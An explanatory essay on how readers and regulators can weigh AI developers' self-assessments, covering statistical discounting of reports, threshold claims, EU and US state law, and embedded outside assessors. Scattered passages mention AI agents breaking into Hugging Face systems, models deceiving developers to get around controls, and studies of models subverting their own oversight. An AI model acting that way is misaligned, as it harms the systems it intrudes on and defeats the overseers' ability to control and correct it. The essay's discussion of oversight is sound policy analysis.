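When a developer reports a quantity, such as how much AI speeds up its staff, a reader usually has some idea of the answer already. A standard statistical formula combines the two. It treats the report as the true value plus the developer's bias plus random noise, and assumes that each follows a bell curve:

estimate = μ + w(r − β − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + s² + κ²).

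| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Best estimate before the report | 1 (a speed-up of 2 times) |
| τ | Uncertainty of that estimate | 0.5 |
| r | The reported number | 2 (a speed-up of 4 times) |
| s | Random noise in the report | 0.25 |
| β | Expected bias of the report | 0.5 (too high by 1.4 times) |
| κ | Uncertainty about the bias | 0 or 0.75 |
| w | Weight of the report, from 0 to 1 | Calculated |

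The uncertainties are standard deviations. Because speed-ups multiply, the table measures them in doublings, so 2 times is one doubling and 4 times is two. The prior estimate in this illustration allows for a true speed-up of about 1 to 4 times. The report is the average answer from 16 employees. Their individual answers have a standard deviation of one doubling, so the average has a standard deviation of 1/√16, or 0.25, of a doubling.

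Most of these inputs are invented, but there is some evidence for the bias. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of 1.49 (119/80), or 0.57 doublings.

If the reader knows the bias exactly, κ is 0 and the report gets a weight of 0.25/0.3125, or 0.8. The estimate becomes 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 doublings, a speed-up of 2.6 times. If κ is 0.75, the weight falls to 0.29 and the estimate to 2.2 times. The 95% range is then 1.2 to 3.9 times, hardly narrower than it was before the report. The expected bias is the same in both cases, but uncertainty about it lowers the weight because the reader is less sure how much of the gap between 2 and 4 is real.

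Surveying 130 employees instead of 16 almost eliminates the noise but raises the weight only from 0.29 to 0.30, because κ describes a bias that all the employees share. Several of METR's objections to Anthropic's February survey are reasons to use a large κ.

Measuring the bias would help much more. If participants in trials like METR's fixed-task pilot also estimate the speed-up before they learn the result, the gap between their estimates and the measured speed-up is a direct measure of the bias. Repeating this with different tasks and companies would show how much the bias varies.

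A developer's estimate can also be too low, especially when the company is near a capability threshold. Lowering it to correct for overestimation would then make the error worse.

Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reported productivity gains from AI to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing power. In their model, this requires each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The engineers' reports implied about 9%, which suggested that progress is not yet self-sustaining. That conclusion is stronger if the engineers exaggerated their gains and weaker if they understated them. Cunningham and colleagues add that the figure has been rising, so even an accurate past average could be too low for the next model.

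### What "below the threshold" is worth

When a developer says a model is below a capability threshold, there is no number to correct, but a reader can still ask how likely the developer would be to say so if the model were above it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is above the threshold. If it is below, the developer says so 98% of the time. If it is above, the developer still says "below" 60% of the time because of weak tests or wishful thinking.

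Out of 10,000 such models, 500 are above the threshold, and the developer calls 300 of them "below". It also says "below" about 9,310 of the other 9,500. A model that the developer calls "below" therefore has a 300/9,610, or 3.1%, chance of being above the threshold. The developer's statement cuts the original 5% risk by less than half. If better testing reduced the rate of false reassurance from 60% to 20%, the chance would fall to 1.1%.

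A developer's judgment that a model is below a threshold is less reassuring when the model is already close to it. If the chance that the model is above the threshold starts at 40%, a "below" from the weaker tester lowers it to 29%, and one from the better tester lowers it to 12%. METR thought Anthropic's July 2026 models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, so a reader of the company's August report should have started from a figure well above 5%.

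A developer's repeated reassurance adds little unless it rests on new evidence. Two reassurances based on independent tests would reduce the chance from 5% to 1.9%, even if each test had a 60% rate of false reassurance. If the second test had the same blind spot as the first, the chance would stay at 3.1%, where it stood after one test.

A developer can lower its rate of false reassurance by testing with more compute, setting the pass mark in advance and letting outsiders look for mistakes. Nobody has measured this rate for any AI developer, but readers can at least try rates of 20% and 60% and see whether their decision changes.

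### When a developer warns of danger

People usually give extra credence to a claim that hurts the person who makes it, because such claims are rarely made when they are false. In the example with the weaker tester, the developer says "above" for 40% of the models above the threshold but only 2% of those below it. One such warning raises the chance that a model is above the threshold from 5% to 51%, a much larger change than the reassurance produced.

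That conclusion depends almost entirely on the 2% false-alarm rate. If warnings attract customers or investors, the developer might issue them for 20% of its safe models, and the same warning would then raise the chance only to about 10%. People who disagree about whether AI companies' warnings are honest or marketing are in effect disagreeing about this rate.

A warning can be costly, as when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a few customers. Mowshowitz argues that people inside the companies had long said publicly that what they saw was alarming, and that outsiders surprised by METR's findings should have believed them.

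A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities, and critics suspected OpenAI of using warnings about GPT-2 this way. Warnings may also help a large company by supporting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Anthropic had several of these motives at once in 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down. Slower development would cost Anthropic revenue, but a coordinated slowdown would also restrain its competitors, so the call was less clearly against its interest than slowing down alone would have been.

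The audience also matters. A warning in a share-sale filing may put off investors, but it protects the company from later complaints that it hid the risk, so lawyers have reason to include even unlikely dangers. A statement that a particular model has crossed a particular threshold is stronger evidence than such a warning, especially if the company then gives up sales because of it.

The record of developers' warnings is too short to show how far to trust them. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were probably excessive, but AISI's tests supported OpenAI's later warning about GPT-6 Astra. A reader who accepted both warnings, or dismissed both as marketing, would probably have been wrong about one of them.

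### Why a flat discount fails

People who followed AI forecasts closely may object to any adjustment of a developer's estimate. Company leaders often predicted recent benchmark progress more accurately than outsiders did, so discounting their predictions would have made many forecasts worse.

The objection is right about a flat discount, which can make an accurate forecast too slow. METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or roughly 10-fold a year. Suppose a developer had predicted the faster rate and a cautious reader had added 50% to the doubling time. The reader would have expected a doubling every 5.25 months, or about 5-fold growth a year, which is half the actual rate.

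It is better to estimate the bias separately for each kind of claim and to allow for it being zero or negative. Companies' record of delayed launches justifies adding time to their announced launch dates. Leaders' forecasts of benchmark scores have no such record of delay, and systems reached some of those scores earlier than forecast.

A reader's own starting estimate may also be the larger source of error. Suppose a reader shared Greenblatt's low forecast for 2026 and started from 1.2, then treated Anthropic's later figure of "at least 1.5" as Anthropic's best estimate and assumed no bias. Whatever the weight, the formula would give an answer between 1.2 and 1.5, but METR's estimate was about 2. The reader could have got closer by treating "at least 1.5" as a minimum, by allowing for a developer that underreports, or by checking how often outsiders' earlier forecasts had been too low.

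The faster progress was also uneven. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and developers have deliberately trained their models. It found no acceleration in the fourth, a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, but had too little older data to rule it out. A developer's good record of forecasting mathematics scores is therefore a reason to trust its next such forecast, but a much weaker reason to trust its forecast of when AI will run a laboratory or replace an office's staff.

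## How rules and oversight can use developers' self-assessments

Readers can only discount a developer's claim after it appears, but lawmakers and outside assessors can change how the developer arrives at it. They can set what the developer must test, who sees the evidence and the penalties for false statements. So far, the laws of the EU, California and New York leave most of the judgment to the developer.

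### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Most leading developers signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

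California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Both laws put their main duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year.

| | EU code of practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
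| Start date | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What the developer must publish | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk | Its safety framework, and a report with each new model | Its safety framework |
| Outside check before release | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None, but the developer must describe any it used | None |
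| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is more (for breaking the Act) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU code does the most to allow for poor judgment by developers. When signatories compare a model with their criteria for acceptable risk, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for possible weak elicitation of the model's capabilities and for how accurate similar assessments have been. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk and state what would invalidate their case for release.

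The company still writes the risk tiers, sets the safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It doesn't need independent evaluators if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searches properly and finds none who are qualified. The EU's AI Office can question the company's decision and eventually restrict the model, but the company doesn't need the office's approval to release it.

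In California, a large developer must explain in a framework how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must then follow that framework. The state can sue a developer that breaks its framework, but would have a much weaker case if the framework were vague. A company that promises to stop at a precise score therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises to weigh all the evidence.

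SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. This matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on a model OpenAI never meant to release. Developers must send California summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but nobody has to check whether the assessments are right. New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and that office could eventually employ people able to check such assessments.

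The US government has also overruled a developer without a new law. According to the blog post *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a government agency reviewed and approved the thresholds for Anthropic's cybersecurity filters during negotiations that ended a 19-day suspension around the start of July 2026. The post calls the filters "de facto regulation" because Anthropic can no longer loosen them as an ordinary product decision.

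### Thresholds, margins and pass marks

If a threshold depends only on what testers have observed, safeguards may come too late. Suppose a model scores 80% of the threshold, scores rise by 10% a month and stronger safeguards take four months to build. Models will cross the threshold in about 2.3 months. A developer that starts work now will finish the safeguards about 1.7 months late, while one that waits until a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold will finish four months late.

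Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration already covers expected as well as observed progress, and in November 2026 the company said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected. However, outsiders can't easily check an expectation. "Expect" could mean a 51% chance next month or a 10% chance next year, so a rule would have to name a probability and a period, such as a 20% chance within six months. Even if forecasts were perfectly calibrated, four out of five alarms raised at exactly 20% would be false, because no model would cross the threshold in the following six months.

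A safety margin accounts for errors in the test itself. For example, a rule could require safeguards whenever a model's score plus its margin of error reaches the threshold. In Anthropic's trial of biological weapons planning, where the threshold was 70%, this rule would have required safeguards for Claude Opus 4 (76% with the margin included) but not for Claude Sonnet 4 (53%), which matches what Anthropic decided.

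Larger margins catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Suppose the threshold is 60 points and random error in the test has a standard deviation of 10. Without a margin, a model whose true ability is exactly 60 scores below the line half the time. Lowering the line to about 44 reduces that chance to 5%, but a model whose true ability is 45 then scores above the line 56% of the time instead of 7%. More accurate tests allow a smaller margin, so such a rule gives developers a reason to pay for them.

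A safety margin cannot be relied on to cover errors that its designers did not foresee. When AISI raised the token budget in its tests, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete rose about sevenfold. A developer that had tested with the smaller budget and added 20% for safety would still have greatly underestimated what the models could do.

Regulators could also require developers to choose their tests and set pass marks before they see any results. Otherwise a developer can find reasons to discount a high score. Anthropic set pass marks for its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.5 but not for the one on Opus 4.6. Setting the mark in advance doesn't stop a company from choosing an easy test, though. Similarly, a drug company can follow every rule of trial design and still compare its drug with a placebo.

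The threshold may also turn out to be wrong. Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of research skill, but the company was probably right that this did not make the model a researcher. A strict rule would have forced Anthropic to act on tests it no longer trusted. Letting developers overrule a test result would be more practical, provided they publish the original threshold, the result and their reason. California similarly requires developers to publish and justify important changes to their frameworks within 30 days.

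### Surveys and predictions

METR's criticisms of the Opus 4.6 survey suggest how to run a better one. An outsider could draw a random sample of staff, ask each person for a percentage without hinting at what the company expects, and follow up with some people who gave low answers and some who gave high ones. The company would publish every answer and the number of people who did not answer.

The outsider could also measure the effect of the wording by asking half of the staff for the chance that a model can do a job and the other half for the chance that it can't. If the averages are 15% and 70%, the second group's answer implies a 30% chance that the model can do it. The wording has then shifted the estimate by about 15 points, and the company should report a range rather than one figure.

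These improvements have drawbacks and limits. In a small team, colleagues can often guess who gave an unusual answer, but complete anonymity would rule out follow-up questions. Precise percentages can also look more trustworthy than they are. No survey design removes optimism that the whole staff shares.

To measure that shared bias, a regulator has to compare predictions with results. It could use the estimates developers make under the EU code of when their models will reach the next risk tier, especially since developers may give them as probabilities. But developers send these estimates to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Each developer also defines its own tiers, which makes companies hard to compare. If a regulator asked every developer the same questions, none could improve its record by choosing easy ones.

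A useful record of a developer's forecasts would take time to build. If a developer says it is 80% confident in its forecasts but is right only 60% of the time, a regulator would need about 30 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence. A developer that answers five questions about each of three models a year would make 30 forecasts in two years, but the regulator would probably need longer because answers about the same model tend to be right or wrong together.

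Forecasts of an unreleased model's abilities would be valuable to competitors, so developers could give the regulator sealed forecasts, to be opened after the release. A harder problem is that developers partly control the outcomes. A company that has predicted a low score can make the prediction come true by testing the model less thoroughly, so somebody else should run the tests used to check the forecasts.

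### Dissent, incidents and false statements

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking.

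Neither law would have done much for the testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. They had no crime or catastrophe to report, and their employer had already heard them. A requirement that OpenAI record their doubts alongside its decision to release would have helped. A rule could require this for every major release, along with the probability of problems that each dissenting employee gives. After a few years, the company would know whose objections tend to predict problems.

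A written objection could become evidence in a later lawsuit. Managers may therefore discourage people from writing one, and cautious employees may object to every release to protect themselves. A regulator could reduce both problems by keeping these records confidential unless serious harm occurs.

Incident rules have a similar gap because they mostly cover harm that has already happened. California's definition includes deaths and injuries from loss of control of a model or from stolen models, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic's eleven months of missing filters probably would not count, since they led to no known harm and no model had deceived anyone.

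Reporting near misses too could help rival developers, because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic found its own three cases of unauthorised access only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had reported what one of its teams saw in May, Anthropic might have looked for them two months earlier. But candour can make a company look dangerous, so a regulator that wants honest reports would have to keep some confidential. It should also ask how many test runs each developer did, so it can compare incident rates.

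Short reporting deadlines help other companies respond but make the reports less accurate. After its alert on July 19, OpenAI needed a day or two to connect its agents to the break-in and about a month more to publish a full account. The EU code addresses this problem because it calls for a quick first report and fuller ones later.

California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception protects honest mistakes, but it may also protect a company that has persuaded itself of a convenient conclusion. The $1 million fine is a weak deterrent. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in less than eleven minutes, and the EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

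Securities law is stricter. In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for a material false statement in its registration documents, or for leaving out facts whose absence makes a statement misleading. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits facts that undercut it. If a developer told investors that its research was "not yet" twice as fast but privately thought it plausible that it was, the investors could ask a court whether the developer should have mentioned that doubt.

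This kind of liability covers both exaggerated abilities and hidden risks, since investors can lose money from either. But it protects shareholders and not the people a dangerous model might harm. It also encourages companies to issue precautionary warnings, which make it harder to tell which dangers they take seriously.

### Embedded assessors

Companies have begun to give outsiders internal access to check their judgments. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It mentioned that companies had pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

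METR's six people at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception, and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

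| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with internal tools and free contact with staff | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | Not reported | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
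| Veto | None | None over a finding merely because it is unfavourable | None over the report, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Delay | Not reported | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one |

METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Sam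 Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

### What the companies' rights protect and what they can hide

Every right in the table protects something legitimate. Anthropic's agreed categories for redaction include customers' data, which customers expect to stay private, legally privileged communications, which let lawyers give frank advice, and the design of its models, which a rival could copy. But these redactions could also hide information about safety. If a company has its lawyers investigate an incident, the findings might be privileged, and a new design might be what makes a model harder to monitor.

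The new terms are still stricter than those for METR's assessment of Anthropic's research acceleration. In that assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR can now say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, and OpenAI's assessors may explain how redactions affect their conclusions. Readers can therefore learn that something is missing and how much it matters, but they still can't judge the missing evidence themselves.

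OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models protects unannounced products, but it also covers the models that reportedly worry its employees most. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on those findings, but the public will learn only about released models.

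A company that can delay publication of an assessor's findings has time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. It could also use the delay to launch a product or sell shares before bad news comes out. A fixed deadline, after which the assessor may publish whether or not the flaw is fixed, would keep most of the security benefit and limit such misuse. Security researchers commonly give software companies a 90-day deadline of this kind.

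The rules about employees have drawn the most criticism. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents a report from relying on a misinformed employee's offhand remark. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate remark out of the report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined.

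OpenAI also approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), so an employee with a serious worry can't raise it with them in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

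A company can also control an assessment less visibly, by choosing which assessors to approve. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest, which is normal for a company with secrets, but it could use the same power to exclude someone likely to be harsh. Transluce has promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI declines. Listing the staff OpenAI rejects, if those people consent, would be just as useful.

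### Who should decide?

Some people would rely mainly on developers, because outsiders know too little and work too slowly. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will last four months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so an outside assessment can easily finish after the next model is released. Outsiders also underestimated AI progress for years, and AISI expected models to take much longer to defeat its hardest simulated network than they did.

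However, developers can share what they know. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers also don't always know what is happening inside their own company. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. Developers also have a motive to underestimate risk when a system is near a threshold. German banks knew their borrowers better than anyone else did, but they gave lower estimates of risk when those estimates determined how much capital they had to hold.

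Others want independent audits to be compulsory. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required annual audits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders also need access long before a model is finished. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose before the final version, so tests of that version could not have caught it. Such tests also reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover all its internal use. A voluntary programme can provide earlier access, but the company can withdraw it when the findings become inconvenient.

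Auditors who are both competent and independent are hard to find. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, too many personal ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about the dangers of AI. The two complaints suggest opposite biases, since friendships with company employees might make evaluators too lenient and existing fears about AI might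 make them too severe.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but depends on companies for access. It produced 12 of its 15 listed evaluation reports in partnership with a developer, and the other three covered Chinese models. Payment from the developer creates a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it but, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

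An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports Anthropic on this point. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors randomly assigned to some factories instead. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. They were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

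But pollution is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify and nobody has a settled method for testing whether a model would try to escape human control. Without such standards, an audit is just another expert opinion. She would rather have the evidence itself made public, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. That would make an auditor's independence matter less, but the evidence she wants is often what companies most want to redact.

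A third group wants developers to prove that a model is safe before they train or use it further. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a developer may go ahead unless someone shows that the model is dangerous. The proposal fits what AISI and others have found about elicitation, since testers may fail to show danger only because they did not try hard enough. It would also give developers a reason to produce better evidence instead of waiting for outsiders to ask for it.

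The strongest objection to requiring developers to prove that a model is safe is that nobody can yet do this for a very capable model. A strict rule would therefore stop nearly everything, while under a lenient one, whatever argument the company wrote would pass. Even a fairly good rule would hold back many harmless models. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Developers left to themselves recognise four of the dangerous models and wrongly hold back about 20 harmless ones. A rule that demands proof stops nine of the dangerous models, but also 297 harmless ones whose developers can't prove they are safe. The rule thus stops five more dangerous models but holds back 277 more harmless ones, or about 55 for each additional dangerous model stopped.

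Whether those delays are acceptable depends on how bad the danger is and how long they last. Fifty-five short delays would be easy to justify if they prevented a catastrophe, but hard to justify if they prevented another sycophantic chatbot. A regulator could therefore demand proof only when a model comes within a safety margin of a threshold for catastrophic harm. Someone other than the developer would have to set that threshold, and the rule would have to cover internal use. Otherwise companies could keep their most dangerous models in-house, where the models can do harm even without being released.
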